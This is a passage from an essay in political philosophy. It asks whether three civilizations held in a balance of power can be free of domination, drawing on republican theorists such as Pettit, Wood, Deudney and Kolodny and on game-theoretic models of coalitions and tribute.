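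A realist can therefore accept that A, B and C are free in Hobbes's or Waltz's sense without taking a view on whether they are free in Pettit's. To explain why A does not attack, a realist only has to say what A would lose by attacking. This explanation leaves open whether the prospect of those losses gives B any control over A's power to attack.

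## The view that freedom needs shared institutions

Machiavelli's *Discourses on Livy* describes a restraint that lasted only as long as the fear that caused it. After the Romans drove out their kings, the Tarquins, the nobles treated the common people (the plebs) gently, because an angry plebs might have helped the Tarquins return. Once the Tarquins were dead, the nobles began to harm the plebs in every way they could. After much turmoil, the Romans created the tribunes, officers of the plebs who could obstruct the nobles even when the nobles faced no threat from outside Rome.

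A, B and C are in the position of the Roman nobles and plebs while the Tarquins lived. Some political theorists would say that the three civilizations cannot be free until they have an institution like the tribunes. These theorists disagree about how much the civilizations would have to share. Some think a union whose members can block one another would be enough, and others want a common authority that can make its members obey.

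### Checks inside a mixed constitution

A mixed constitution divides government among bodies that can each block the others. Polybius described Rome's in Book VI of his *Histories*. The consuls commanded the armies, but they depended on the senate for grain, clothing and pay, and the senate decided each year whether to extend a general's command. The people could reject treaties, and they called consuls to account at the end of their term. A single tribune could stop the senate from passing a decree or even meeting. The people also had reasons to be careful, since the senate controlled public contracts and senators judged most of the important lawsuits. Polybius thought that whenever one part grew too ambitious the others could hold it back, and that a common danger made all three work together.

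Machiavelli thought that the quarrels between nobles and plebs had kept Rome free because they led to the laws that protected liberty, though many writers blamed them for Rome's troubles. He was inclined to make the plebs the guardians of liberty, since they wanted only to avoid being dominated, while the nobles wanted to dominate.

In Book XI of *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), Montesquieu stated the general principle that power has to check power, because people with power tend to abuse it until they meet a limit. He distinguished the power to enact from the power to prevent, which is the right to annul someone else's decision. In his idealized England, each house of the legislature can reject the other's bills, and the king can reject the bills of both. Montesquieu thought that events would force such a government to act despite these vetoes, and that its parts would then have to act together.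 He wanted a government under which no citizen needed to fear another, which is close to Pettit's eyeball test.

In Federalist 51 (1788), one of the essays urging Americans to adopt the Constitution, James Madison thought that for officials to use these powers, each branch needed both the legal means to resist the others and a personal motive: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." He also counted on power being divided twice, first between the states and the union and then among the branches of each.

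If A, B and C lived under such a constitution, A could not settle a disputed planet on its own authority. It would need a vote in which B had a say, and B could stop the settlement by refusing, without fighting. If A claimed that the planet was not in dispute, a court would decide.

### Bargaining under law

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith described a looser kind of check in *American Capitalism* (1952). A few large firms dominated many American industries and competed only weakly with one another. Galbraith thought that the main restraint on them came from strong customers and suppliers, and he called this countervailing power. The large firms' power gave their customers and suppliers a reason to organize. Chain stores bargained down food manufacturers' prices, and the strongest trade unions formed where corporations were strongest, as in steel.

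George Stigler, another economist, objected that two powerful parties might share the gains and pass none on to consumers. Galbraith conceded that the check failed when demand was very high, because employers could then grant large wage rises and raise prices to cover them.

Galbraith's steel companies and unions look like A and B, since neither commands the other and each can hurt the other by refusing to deal. But refusing to deal was nearly the worst they could lawfully do. In 1892, striking steelworkers at Homestead, Pennsylvania, fought a gun battle with guards hired by the Carnegie company, and men on both sides died. By Galbraith's time, American law required employers to bargain with unions, and he saw helping the weaker side to organize as one of the government's main tasks. Countervailing power therefore supports the case for a balance only where somebody limits what the two sides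 can do to each other, and nobody does that for A and B.

### What threats leave out

A consul needed the senate to supply grain before he could march far, but A can build, load and launch a fleet without the consent of B or anyone else. B can only fight or retaliate after A has decided.

Refusing is also far riskier for B than it was for a tribune, who could usually veto a decree with little danger to himself. B must endanger its own worlds to refuse, so it will probably say nothing about a delayed cargo or a small encroachment. A can therefore do as it likes in many matters that are not worth a war, whereas a veto can protect someone in small matters too.

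A threat doesn't settle who is right, either. If A and B both claim a planet, the more determined one may get it, but the loser hasn't accepted the result and will try again when its prospects improve. Under a constitution, they get a ruling that binds both the winner and the loser.

Vetoes have their own dangers. In Poland-Lithuania a single deputy could break up the parliament and cancel everything it had passed, and foreign powers learned to bribe deputies to do this. A body that can hold up the budget can use this power to extort favours. Pettit accepts that a state that acts through several bodies needs procedures for resolving conflicts among their commitments, because otherwise, as Hobbes warned, it would be several sovereigns rather than one.

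A more basic realist objection is that a veto stops nothing unless armed people respect it. In 133 BC the tribune Tiberius Gracchus had a colleague voted out of office for vetoing his land reform. In 88 BC the consul Sulla marched his legions into Rome, and none of the checks Polybius had admired could stop soldiers who obeyed their general instead of the senate. If this objection is right, the Roman constitution had always depended on a balance of force, or at least on generals who did not test it. Anyone who wants to extend checks and balances to civilizations therefore has to explain who would control the weapons.

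### Deudney's third kind of order

The political scientist Daniel Deudney has the most developed answer. Realists usually offer a choice between anarchy and hierarchy, which is order through subordination. Deudney adds "negarchy", an order that consists mainly of mutual restraints. *Bounding Power* (Deudney, 2010) presents negarchy as the forgotten core of republican thinking about security, and realism and liberalism as fragments of that thinking. Deudney argues that people are secure only if they avoid the extremes of both anarchy and hierarchy, and that technology has widened the area in which they have to do so. He concludes that security in the nuclear age requires a mutually restraining world government.

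According to Takashi Inoguchi's (2008) review of *Bounding Power*, the book's theory is that physical conditions, such as a mountain barrier or a lack of advanced weapons, can restrain violence, and that where they don't, people have to construct restraints themselves. So A, B and C might not need a union if they were far enough apart, but they would need one if their weapons could cross the distance.

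Deudney's main historical case is the American union from 1787 to 1861, which he calls the Philadelphian system after the city where delegates wrote the constitution. In *The Philadelphian system*, Deudney (1995) argues that the union was not a state in the full sense, because it had no monopoly on legitimate violence. He does not class it as a system of states either, because its members had too little autonomy.

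Most of the armed men belonged to the states' militias. Congress could call the militias out to enforce its laws, put down rebellions and repel invasions, but the states appointed the officers. In Federalist 46, Madison estimated that the union could support an army of at most 25,000 or 30,000 men, and that it would face nearly half a million militiamen if it used that army against the states. The arrangement also carried the risk that militias would refuse to enforce the law. Shortly before the constitution was written, the Massachusetts militia had refused to suppress a rebellion of debtors, and the alarm this caused won support for a stronger union.

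The constitution also restricted the states. Without the consent of Congress, a state could not keep troops or warships in peacetime, make agreements with another state or a foreign power, or go to war unless an enemy had invaded it or was about to. The Supreme Court could hear disputes between states. Each state had two senators regardless of its population, which Madison called an instrument for preserving the states' remaining sovereignty. A federal law needed the agreement of several bodies, each chosen in a different way. Deudney points out that this system of vetoes protected minorities by requiring more than a simple majority.

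For more than seventy years no state in the union went to war with another. Deudney thinks the union differed fundamentally from the European system, although both contained a balance of power. A review on the blog *The Long View*, however, concludes from his account that the early union differed only in degree from the Europe of the Congress of Vienna, the peace conference of 1814–15. The states' obligations to one another seem too extensive for that. Europe had no court that could hear a case between France and Austria, and no assembly that could call out both their armies. But the union also contained a balance of the European kind, between states that allowed slavery and states that did not, and this balance eventually destroyed the union.

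### Why the union broke down

Every new state brought two more senators, so politicians tried to admit states in pairs, one slave and one free. Maine and Missouri were admitted this way in 1820 and 1821. California broke the tie when it entered as a free state in 1850. After Minnesota and Oregon, both free, joined in succession, Southerners saw expansion into the Caribbean as the only way to recover their position. In Kansas, settlers from the two sides were already killing one another over whether the territory would allow slavery.

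The two sides also disagreed about what kind of union they had joined. John C. Calhoun of South Carolina held that the people of each state had kept their sovereignty, while Daniel Webster of Massachusetts held that sovereignty belonged to a national majority. The constitution had no procedure for leaving, so neither Congress nor the courts could settle to both sides' satisfaction whether a state could leave. When eleven states left in 1860 and 1861, they had governments and militias ready to fight.

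For A, B and C the more worrying cause is growth. The American bargain suited both sides while they expected to grow at about the same rate, and the South left when it foresaw a permanent minority. If A's economy grew twice as fast as C's, C might come to think the same about any assembly in which votes followed resources, and A might come to resent one in which they did not. (Whether the three could bind themselves before such a shift, perhaps through treaties that AI systems enforce, is a separate problem.)

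The union also had advantages that civilizations with rival values would lack. Most of its founders shared a language and a legal tradition, and an ocean separated them from the great powers. Deudney accepts that the union arose partly because of its time and place, but thinks it could still be relevant to the European Union and to the control of nuclear weapons. Marquis and Coyne, in *The Philadelphian System and International Federalism*, deny that the system would work internationally. The American record partly supports them, since the union failed over slavery, the question on which its members' values differed most.

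### Kant's league and Wood's global state

A union whose members keep most of the weapons can fall apart, so some republicans want an authority that its members cannot defy. Kant thought that reason required a world republic but that states would not accept one. In *Perpetual Peace* he therefore proposed a "negative surrogate" for it, a league of free states that would protect its members' freedom without making laws for them or coercing them. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) he described a congress of states that its members could dissolve whenever they liked, and contrasted it with the American union, which he thought nobody could dissolve because it rested on a constitution.

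Wood argues that such a league could not make its members free even if it worked perfectly. Every state might join, sincerely accept the most demanding republican principles and live up to them, but any member could still leave at will, and none would be permitted to coerce another. Each would therefore be safe only because the others kept choosing to behave well, and Wood sees no difference in kind between this position and that of a slave whose master gives him great latitude. He grants that a league discourages misconduct, since an offender would lose standing among the members, but a state could resign one day and attack the next without breaking any of the league's rules.

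Wood concludes that freedom from domination requires a global state, though a very limited one. It would give every member the same rights, command enough force to uphold them, and guarantee aid to members in extreme poverty, so that nobody had to depend on a rich neighbour's charity. It would leave domestic government alone. It could make decisions without members' prior approval, but members could contest them through courts, watchdogs, the press and public protest.

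Wood's argument against the league is convincing if freedom requires a guarantee. A supporter of the balance of power would reply that C's forts might be a better guarantee than a distant police force, since C can use them without anyone's permission. Wood's case for the global state therefore depends on his earlier objections to reciprocal power, but those were about countries on Earth, which cannot fortify themselves as well as C can.

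### Could the authority dominate everyone?

An authority strong enough to restrain A could also oppress A, B and C. If each civilization gives a third of its strength to a common fleet, the fleet has 100 units, and A, B and C keep 80, about 67 and about 53. If strength simply adds up, the fleet can defeat any one member but no two together, since even the weakest pair, B and C, has 120. (Any contribution between two sevenths and three eighths gives this result.) Madison's militias similarly left the members able to resist together what none of them could resist alone.

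The danger is that one member might gain control of the fleet. With it, A would have 180 units against the 120 that B and C had kept. Even C would have about 153 against the 147 that A and B had kept.

Much therefore depends on who can give the fleet orders. If all three must agree, A can veto any action against itself, as each permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can today, and the fleet protects nobody from A. If two votes are enough, A and B can send it against C. (Simpson's argument that republican freedom is impossible starts from coalitions of this kind.)

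The usual answer is divided government. The members could mix the crews, give a separate body control of the fuel, as the Roman senate controlled the grain, and require a court to find that C had broken the law before any vote to use force. A and B would then have to corrupt several bodies at once to attack C unlawfully. Wood points to federations such as the early United States. He denies that a further authority would have to supervise the first, and answers the old question of who watches the watchmen by saying that the people they watch do.

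In *A Leap into Darkness* (2013), the philosopher Patrick Taylor Smith gives an example of how this might work. The people of a farming community sleep in a fortified building, and one man, whom they cannot reach, controls the button that unlocks the only door. If nothing checks him, he is another kindly master, even if he always opens the door when they ask. In a different version, he still controls the door but answers to the people inside, who can vote to replace him and have a teleporter remove him from his post.

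The example also shows how much accountability requires, because the teleporter has to work whether or not he cooperates. A common fleet would still depend on its officers' cooperation unless its designers could build such a device. *Domination and enforcement* finds the same weakness in every state.

Voting raises a further difficulty. Pettit counts a decision as free of domination when the people who lose can attribute it to tough luck and not to a hostile or indifferent will. He thinks majority rule can't meet this test where there are more or less permanent minorities. A, B and C are each a permanent minority of one, since none expects to adopt another's values. A vote could satisfy C only if it followed standards that C had also accepted, and a constitution alone cannot supply those standards.

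States might be unable to create even a well-designed authority. Wood imagines that states which already trust one another, such as the members of NATO, would pool their forces first. Small neighbours would then join because they would prefer having a say in the new power to facing it from outside. He concedes that outsiders might suffer more domination in the meantime, and that the strongest states would have the most to lose. If B and C began pooling their forces, A might attack before they finished, to avoid facing 180 units under one command.

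Smith is more pessimistic. He examines Kant's league, a world state and several other proposals, and concludes that each either fails to end domination or cannot come about without damaging the just relations that citizens of legitimate states already have. He thinks reformers may have to do wrong in the hope that success will justify it. Inoguchi has a similar worry about Deudney's book, which does not explain how a world government could arise without the violence and hierarchy it is meant to prevent.

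### Pettit's law of peoples

Pettit looks for something between a mere balance of power and a world state. He set out his proposal in *A Republican Law of Peoples* (2010) and recast it in his 2016 paper. He expects separate states to last, because a state that dissolved itself while others remained would only be giving its territory to another.

Free citizens need a common set of protected choices, such as speech and religion. Pettit thinks free peoples similarly need "sovereign liberties", choices that every people can exercise at the same time. These exclude taking shared resources such as fish stocks at will, and attacking others, except perhaps in retaliation. B would be free to leave its own planets empty but not to keep A's empty. The three civilizations would have to negotiate over harder cases, such as missionaries from C, and Pettit expects the list of liberties to emerge only after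 long debate and compromise.

To judge whether a people has enough protection, he suggests a straight-talk test. Its representatives should be able to speak frankly to those of any other people, without either side having to use the "mealy-mouthed tones of the supplicant" or being entitled to sound like a master. If C's envoys clear their speeches with A first, C fails the test even if A has never sent a ship across the border.

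Pettit relies partly on international bodies and partly on the states' own strength. He notes that strong states may have too much influence over these bodies, so weaker states may need to combine against the strong ones and not just trust the bodies to help. States with rich mineral deposits could agree on environmental rules so that mining companies could not play them off against each other. Similarly, B and C could refuse to bargain separately with A over a trade route, so that A could not offer each a discount for deserting the other. They could do this without creating a ruler, and an agreement they entered freely would not count as domination.

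This institution is more modest than Wood's and probably easier to reach. It is also closer to a balance of power, because its protection comes largely from B and C standing together. But it adds an agreed list of what each party may do, so B and C can tell a violation from an ordinary quarrel, and A knows in advance what would unite them against it. Wood would object that nothing forces B to help C if A breaks the agreement.

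### Whose freedom?

Pettit thinks the domination of a people matters only because of its members, who do not fully control their state if an outsider has control over it. He therefore holds that states have a claim to non-domination only if they represent their people, which excludes states that oppress their people or cannot provide basic services. He thinks protecting an oppressive state's independence as an ideal would amount to licensing murder. On this account, C, which forces its religion on its population, would have no claim of its own if A dominated it, but C's people still would.

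Gädeke (2016), in *The Domination of States*, argues that the people's claim cannot be separated from the state's in this way. People under a dictator still have the power, at least in principle, to take over their state and remake it. She imagines a small dictatorship dominated by a far stronger neighbour. Rebels overthrow the dictator and set out to build a free state, but they can build only what the neighbour will tolerate. The neighbour therefore had power over the whole people all along, not just over their ruler.

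A defender of Pettit might answer that outside domination can still be worthwhile if it frees more people than it harms. Gädeke replies that if A decides for itself whether C's people would be better off under its control, A is already exercising the unchecked power that needs justifying. She also distinguishes a single act of interference from lasting power over another state. A might be justified in stopping a massacre in C under rules that bind A as well, but this would not entitle A to do as it liked with C permanently. She concludes that an international order should admit every state as a member.

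She thinks that people can be dominated in what they do together. An orchestra that wants to play Mahler's Fifth might be forbidden to, for example, even if each player is otherwise free. This does not make the civilization valuable apart from its members. But admitting every state to shared institutions can also protect domination within those states. The American union protected its member states very well from one another, yet in 1860 nearly four million people in them were slaves. The checks that kept the national majority from overriding the South also helped to preserve slavery, and the constitution made escape harder by obliging free states to return people who had fled.

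Gädeke's case for including oppressive states depends on their people's power to remake them. People keep that power in principle even under a harsh human dictatorship, because soldiers can refuse to shoot. A civilization run by AI could be worse in this respect. If the kind of constitution-enforcing AI that MacAskill describes controlled C's police and army, C's people might lose that power completely. Protecting C from A would then no longer protect any chance of their one day governing themselves. Gädeke's question about who decides would remain, since C's people would have no more control over A than over the AI.

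## Is a deterred rival still a dominating one?

A common court would restrain A partly by ensuring that A would suffer for attacking B, and B's missiles already do that. If A's fear of the court's fleet could help to make B free, it isn't obvious why A's fear of B's missiles could not. On Pettit's definition, A dominates B only if A's capacity to interfere is uncontrolled, so the answer depends on what counts as control.

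### Four reasons why A might leave B alone

Suppose A wants to settle a planet that B keeps empty. A might hold back because it cannot harm B at all. Perhaps none of its ships can travel that far, and it has nothing B needs. A then has no capacity to interfere with B, so there is nothing to control and A does not dominate B.

A might build better ships one day. In his 2026 paper, Pettit distinguishes having the power to interfere from possibly gaining it later. B can object to A's power if A already has ships that could take the planet at will, however unlikely A is to use them. Until A builds such ships, B faces only a risk, which should worry B more the larger it is. The boundary is blurry, since a civilization with idle shipyards might be a year away from having a fleet.

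Alternatively, A might be able to attack but certain to lose. A needs nobody's approval to launch, so nobody controls its power to try. But a losing attack would not stop B from keeping the planet empty, so A has no power over that choice. That changes if a failed attack could still do damage. If A's ships would destroy three of B's stations before the forts stopped them, A could impose that loss as a penalty for B's choice, which Pettit counts as interference. Forts also sometimes fail, so B's freedom is a matter of degree.

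In the case of mutual ruin, A could take the planet or even destroy B, but B would ruin A in return. A still has the full capacity to interfere, and republican theorists could disagree about whether B's missiles control that capacity.

Or A and B might live under a law they control together. The law forbids A to take the planet, and a court would punish A for doing so. A's ships could still make the journey, but republicans would say A's power is now under control. Pettit compares laws to antibodies, which make people immune just by being in their blood, whether or not they know it.

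To A, however, forts, missiles and courts can all look like terms in one calculation. Let *v* be the value of the planet to A, *p* the chance that an attack succeeds, *c* the cost of mounting it, *q* the chance that someone punishes A afterwards, and *L* the loss from that punishment. Attacking pays if

*pv* > *c* + *qL*.

Forts lower *p*, the chance that an attack succeeds. Missiles raise *L*, the loss A would suffer as a penalty, and a good court raises *q*, the chance that A suffers it. Suppose the planet is worth 10 to A, success is certain, and the attack itself causes A no losses. A court that is 90% likely to impose a loss of 20 deters A, because the expected penalty is 18. Missiles that would inflict a loss of 1,000 also deter A, even if A thinks there is only a 2% chance that B would launch them, because the expected penalty is 20. If the court controls A's power and the missiles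 do not, the difference must therefore lie in something this calculation leaves out.

### Is the fear of ruin a form of control?

There is a good case that a deterred rival is no longer a dominating one. For Pettit, a dominating party can interfere with little difficulty or danger, but a deterred rival cannot attack without bringing about its own ruin.

The missiles also give B robust protection, which a kindly master's goodwill cannot. Attacking would ruin A whether A is indifferent to B's empty planets or finds them intolerable. This fits Wood's view that an assured penalty can be enough to prevent domination.

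The objection is that the missiles work only through A's own judgement. A has to want to survive, and to believe that the missiles work and that B would use them. With the numbers above, A would attack if it put the chance of a launch below 1%. Forts would stop A whatever it believed. But this objection would also count against much of the law, because a court's penalties work through the offender's judgement too, and someone who doesn't mind prison can commit a crime that the police are too late to prevent.

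Pettit's eyeball test, under which free people have no good reason to fear or defer to others, doesn't settle the matter either, because he has worded it in different ways. In 2024, he ruled out reasons that come from an imbalance of interfering power. In 2026, he ruled out reasons based on others' power to interfere and did not mention imbalance. Two civilizations that could destroy each other have good reason for fear even if their power is balanced, so they would pass the 2024 version of the test but fail the 2026 version. Pettit probably did not mean the change to matter this much, since he was writing about citizens under a common law, who do not threaten each other with destruction.

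### Law and deterrence

Law works only partly by deterrence. Police stop some crimes in progress, and many people obey the law without thinking about punishment. H. L. A. Hart, a legal philosopher, argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that law is not just a gunman's threat on a larger scale, because at least some people, especially officials, treat its rules as standards that everyone ought to meet. Still, most legal systems would protect people badly if nobody feared punishment.

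Republicans also can't say that only legal penalties count as control. Pettit allows that social norms, or the prospect of being slighted or ostracized, may be enough to keep rich people from using some of their power over others. He thinks law is essential for defining people's basic liberties, but not always for defending them. If the threat of ostracism can sometimes control a rich person's power, the threat of annihilation might also control A's.

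Legal penalties, unlike B's deterrent, do not depend on the victim's strength. A court can punish a strong man for robbing a frail one, whereas B is safe only while its missiles work. The law therefore offers much better protection to anyone who might become weak, but that doesn't show that A dominates B now. By Pettit's distinction, the chance that B will lose its missiles is only a chance that A will come to dominate it. Reciprocal power, which Pettit lists as a way to end domination, also relies on the potential victim's strength.

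The victim's strength matters more once deterrence has failed. Wood thinks penalties serve to vindicate the victim's status and, ideally, undo the wrong, as well as to deter. A court could order A to give the planet back, and the other members could help enforce the order. B's missiles are useful to it only as a deterrent, because launching them would ruin A without recovering the planet, and B might not survive the war.

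A second difference is that A and B share control of the law and decide together what counts as an offence, but each decides alone what will make it launch its missiles. B could threaten to launch if A lands on the planet, mines within ten light years of it, or sends missionaries for happy minds, and A would have to comply or risk an attack. A can make similar demands of B, so each has some power over the other's conduct but no say in what the other demands.

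Rivals can share control of rules without having a common court. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules to stop their warships and aircraft from harassing or colliding with one another at sea, and their naval officers met regularly to go over complaints. No court could punish a breach, so each side relied mainly on its ability to respond in kind. A and B could agree on what would count as an attack, and each could deter the other from attacking. This would fall short of a common law, but neither would be subject to demands that the other had made up alone.

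Finally, a law can bind the people who enforce it. A judge who robs someone can go to prison like anyone else. The philosopher Niko Kolodny, a critic of republicanism, also thinks it important that officials' decisions apply to the officials themselves. Pettit adds that it matters whether a constitution forces officials to respect such limits or leaves them to do so voluntarily. B's threat, by contrast, forbids A to land on B's planets but leaves B free to land on A's. A can forbid that with its own missiles, so two equals can end up under much the same restrictions, although each enforces only those on the other.

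Shared control seems the most important of these differences. Equals can restrain each other with matching threats, and a civilization that stays strong doesn't need help from a court. But missiles alone can't give A a say in what B forbids. A supporter of the balance could reply that A needs no say as long as B forbids only attacks on what belongs to B, but A and B disagree about what belongs to B. If B used a threat to keep a planet empty, A would see B as imposing its values by force.

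### Definitions that require unequal power

Many philosophers would say that neither civilization dominates the other, whatever weapons they have, because the two are equally powerful. MacRae reports that until recently many theorists made unequal power part of the definition of domination, and most of the rest thought it followed from the definition.

Frank Lovett's *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010) sets three conditions for domination. The weaker party must depend on the relationship, in the sense that it could not leave without hardship or loss. The two parties must be unequal in power. And the stronger party's power must be arbitrary, which for Lovett means that no effective rules, procedures or goals known to everyone concerned constrain it from outside.

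B cannot move its planets away from A, so it meets the condition of dependence. (A civilization that could easily cut off all contact might not.) But if A and B can each destroy the other, neither has more power over the other, so neither dominates. The same might hold for A, with 120 units, and C, with 80. If C could ruin A as completely as A could ruin C, A's extra 40 units would hardly matter. *A non-normative theory of power and domination* (Pansardi, 2013) defines domination more strictly, as an extreme inequality of power, which 120 to 80 probably is not.

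Lovett and Pettit's joint 2019 definition of domination does not require an imbalance of power. A and B could therefore each dominate the other, provided that neither's missiles count as control over the other's power.

Definitions of domination that require an imbalance of power treat two very different situations alike. In Schmidt's Wild West, whoever shoots first kills, and nobody takes revenge. Two civilizations would be in the same position if a surprise attack by either could destroy all of the other's missiles on the ground. They would be much better off if enough missiles would always survive to ruin the attacker. Power is equal in both cases, so these definitions imply that neither involves domination. On an account based on control, the surviving missiles matter because they give the victim some control over the attacker's decision.

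But the idea of control can also make too many relationships count as domination. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers worry about "cheap domination", in which a theory implies that domination is everywhere, so that it becomes a normal part of life and no longer a ground for complaint. If A dominates B merely because it could hurt B by ruining itself too, then every nuclear power today dominates every other, and anyone who could commit a murder dominates the potential victim, even if he would certainly hang for it. A strict republican could answer that this domination is common but avoidable, because shared institutions could end it. That answer works less well for the potential murderer, who already lives under shared institutions.

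### Kolodny's alternative to non-domination

In *The Pecking Order* (2023), Kolodny argues that people's real objection to slavery and caste is to being set beneath someone else. He would therefore replace non-domination with non-subordination, which means not standing in a relation of inferiority to another person. As Pettit explains the view, one person can be inferior to another by being under their power, by having less power over third parties, or by receiving less regard for no good reason. This inferiority is less objectionable, or not at all, if it is brief, limited to a few matters or easy to escape, or if the two are equals at a deeper level.

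Two civilizations that could ruin each other seem to meet this ideal, since neither ranks below the other. A and C might also meet it if they rarely dealt with each other and their difference in strength had little effect.

The ideal may not apply to civilizations, though. Kolodny thinks only individual, natural persons can be subordinate to one another, and that ranking a person below a collective would be "a kind of category mistake". He can still apply the ideal to the state because there are other people behind its offices, and citizens might be inferior to them. One could similarly ask whether B's people are inferior to A's rulers. But if an AI ruled A with no human in charge, then on Kolodny's theory there might be nobody in A for B's people to be inferior to, even if A could crush B at any time.

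Pettit replied to Kolodny in a paper for a colloquium at New York University in September 2026. He accepts that both ideals draw on the same examples but denies that Kolodny's explains them better. He thinks a slave's main complaint is surely about being vulnerable to the master's power, not just about ranking below him.

Pettit also argues that non-subordination is too easy to achieve. On his reading of Kolodny, a difference in power subordinates someone only if the stronger party uses or welcomes it, or the weaker party submits to it. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, the law gives Torvald power over his wife, Nora. On this reading, if Torvald wished Nora well and regretted having this power, he would not subordinate her, although he would still have it. Similarly, an A with 250 units that wished it were weaker might not subordinate anyone. B might even escape subordination by defying A,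 which Pettit finds a surprising thing to demand of the weak. He concludes that Kolodny's ideal gives people much less reason to want laws.

Kolodny objects that republicans worry about what happens in an imaginary world rather than in this one. Pettit answers that a power to interfere is a fact about this world, even if nobody ever uses it. That is a good answer if A is strong and kind. If A would ruin itself by interfering, the situation is more complicated, because B also has power over A.

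### Is a reliable balance enough?

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer raise a different objection to republicanism. They hold that only prevention makes people unfree, and in essays in *Republicanism and Political Theory* (2008) they argued that someone's power over you reduces your freedom only to the extent that it makes prevention likely. Kramer imagines a giant who could easily rule his neighbours but hates the idea and lives quietly in a cave. If he is almost certain never to come down, Kramer thinks the neighbours have lost almost no freedom. By the same reasoning, B would be almost entirely free if the balance were reliable enough, whatever made it reliable.

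Republican theorists reply that B's freedom would still depend on A's will if A could interfere whenever it chose. Pettit gives two reasons to be concerned about someone who has power over you. The first is that they may use it, which matters more the likelier it is, and the second is that they have it at all, which remains a concern however unlikely they are to use it.

Lovett and Pettit deny that this makes republicans indifferent to probability. They want protection that makes interference as unlikely as possible in the event that the other party turns hostile, regardless of how likely it is to turn hostile. The difference is easiest to see if one splits the chance of an attack into two factors:

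chance of attack = chance that A is hostile × chance that a hostile A attacks.

Suppose A has 250 units and is kind, but has a 0.1% chance each century of turning hostile, in which case it would certainly attack B. Now suppose instead that A is always hostile, but B's missiles deter it 99.9% of the time. The chance of an attack is 0.1% per century in both cases, so Carter and Kramer would rate them about equally. Republicans look at the chance that A would attack if it were hostile, which is 100% for the kind A and 0.1% for the deterred one. By this measure, B is far better off with a hostile A that it can deter than with a kind A that it can't.

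Republicans who use this reply against Carter and Kramer therefore give the balance of power some support. They can still object to A's power, but they would have to show that A can use it at will, which again depends on whether the threat of ruin is a form of control.

Carter and Kramer's view is also less favourable to the balance than it first appears. A threat leaves each option open, but as Pettit reports their side's argument, it reduces overall freedom because the person threatened cannot both take the forbidden option and escape the penalty. If A threatens to bomb B's cities unless B settles a planet, B can keep the planet empty or keep its cities safe, but may not be able to do both. Every threat that maintains the balance takes a combination like this away from someone.

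Small risks also add up. If the chance of an attack stays at 0.1% per century, B has about a 37% chance of going 100,000 years without one, and about one chance in 22,000 of going a million years. A balance would have to be much more reliable than that to leave B free for as long as its values last.

The two sides disagree most sharply if A can make its own values permanent. Suppose an AI enforces a constitution that forbids A to attack anyone and that A can never change. The chance of an attack would be close to zero, so Carter and Kramer could call B free even if A had 250 units. A republican would still see A as a kindly master who never changes his mind, unless someone outside A could hold it to the constitution. But it is odd to say that B depends on A's will when that will can't turn against B.

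### What the answer depends on

For each account, the table shows whether A's power makes B unfree or, in Kolodny's terms, inferior. For the sake of comparison, we assume that Kolodny's view can apply to civilizations.

| | Uncontrolled power (Pettit's definition) | Unequal power (Lovett in 2010) | Inferiority (Kolodny) | Probable interference (Carter and Kramer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is far stronger but kind | Yes | Yes | Not if A regrets its power and B does not submit | Hardly |
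| A and B are equal, and whoever strikes first wins | Yes | No | No | Yes, if A is likely to strike |
| A and B would each ruin an attacker | Only if the threat of ruin is not control | No | No | Hardly, if the threat is reliable |
| A and B share an effective law | No | No | No | Hardly |

A deterred rival still dominates if controlling a power means having a say in the rules that govern it, as many defenders of shared institutions believe. It does not dominate if the prospect of a heavy enough loss counts as control, if domination requires an imbalance of power, or if interference takes away freedom only when it is probable.

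Better information would help answer part of this question. B could learn whether its missiles would survive a surprise attack and how likely A is to doubt them, which is nearly everything Carter and Kramer need to know. It would also show whether A and B are equals. But two philosophers could agree on all these facts, including the exact chance of war in each century, and still disagree about whether A's fear gives B control over A's power. They would have to argue about what is wrong with having a kindly master, and whether any of that wrong remains when the slave could burn down the house with both of them inside.

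## Can the coalitions that protect a civilization also dominate it?

C has 80 units to A's 120, so it may need B's protection, but B could also join A against it. Each civilization's possible allies are also the rivals that could combine against it.

### How C survives by paying tribute

In *System stability and the balance of power*, a chapter of their book *The Balance of Power*, Niou, Ordeshook and Rose (1989) used game theory to work out when independent countries can all survive with no ruler above them. In the simplest version of their model, total resources are fixed, a coalition's strength is the sum of its members' resources, and defenders have no advantage. A coalition with more than half of the total can destroy the remaining countries and divide their resources. Each country wants as many resources as it can get but puts its own survival first.

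A winning coalition is minimal if the loss of any one member would stop it from winning. Niou and colleagues call a country essential if it belongs to at least one minimal winning coalition. An essential country can always offer some losing side the help it needs to win. Their central result is that essential countries survive, while a winning coalition can eliminate any others.

A, B and C hold 300 units between them, so a coalition needs more than 150 to win. None of them has that much alone, but any two together do, so all three are essential.

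Suppose A and B threaten to destroy C and divide its 80 units. Once C is gone, whichever of them has more than 150 units can destroy the other, so the only safe split gives 30 units to A and 50 to B, leaving each with 150.

C can prevent the attack by ceding 30 units to A, which changes the distribution to 150, 100 and 50. A now has everything it would have gained from the war. A and B could still defeat C, but any further gain would take A past 150 and let it defeat B. So B will not help A gain more, and A has no reason to fight for B's benefit. A cannot attack alone either, because B and C together also have 150.

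In *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power* (1986), the political scientist R. Harrison Wagner noted that a victim would rather bring one attacker up to exactly half of the total resources than lose everything. Suppose A, B and C hold 120, 100 and 80 units, and A and B threaten C. C would cede 30 units to A, because bringing B up to 150 would take 50 and leave C with only 30. The strongest civilization can also be the one that cedes units. If B and C threatened A, A could save itself by ceding 50 units to B, but it would end up as the smallest of the three.

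### Surviving and keeping what one has

Niou and colleagues call a system stable if no member risks losing its sovereignty, and resource stable if shares of wealth and strength change only because some economies do better than others. The original distribution of 120, 100 and 80 is stable but not resource stable, since all three civilizations survive but a threat can force one of them to give up a large part of its resources. The distribution of 150, 100 and 50 is both stable and resource stable. In the next chapter, *Resource stability and the balance of power*, they argue that instability of resources can itself upset a system and lead to conflict.

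The book's *Summary and conclusions* places the work in the realist tradition and holds that countries pursuing narrow national interests can produce a stability that ensures sovereignty. A republican would want much more for C. C has kept its sovereignty in the sense that it still exists, but it has given up more than a third of its resources under a threat, which Pettit counts as interference.

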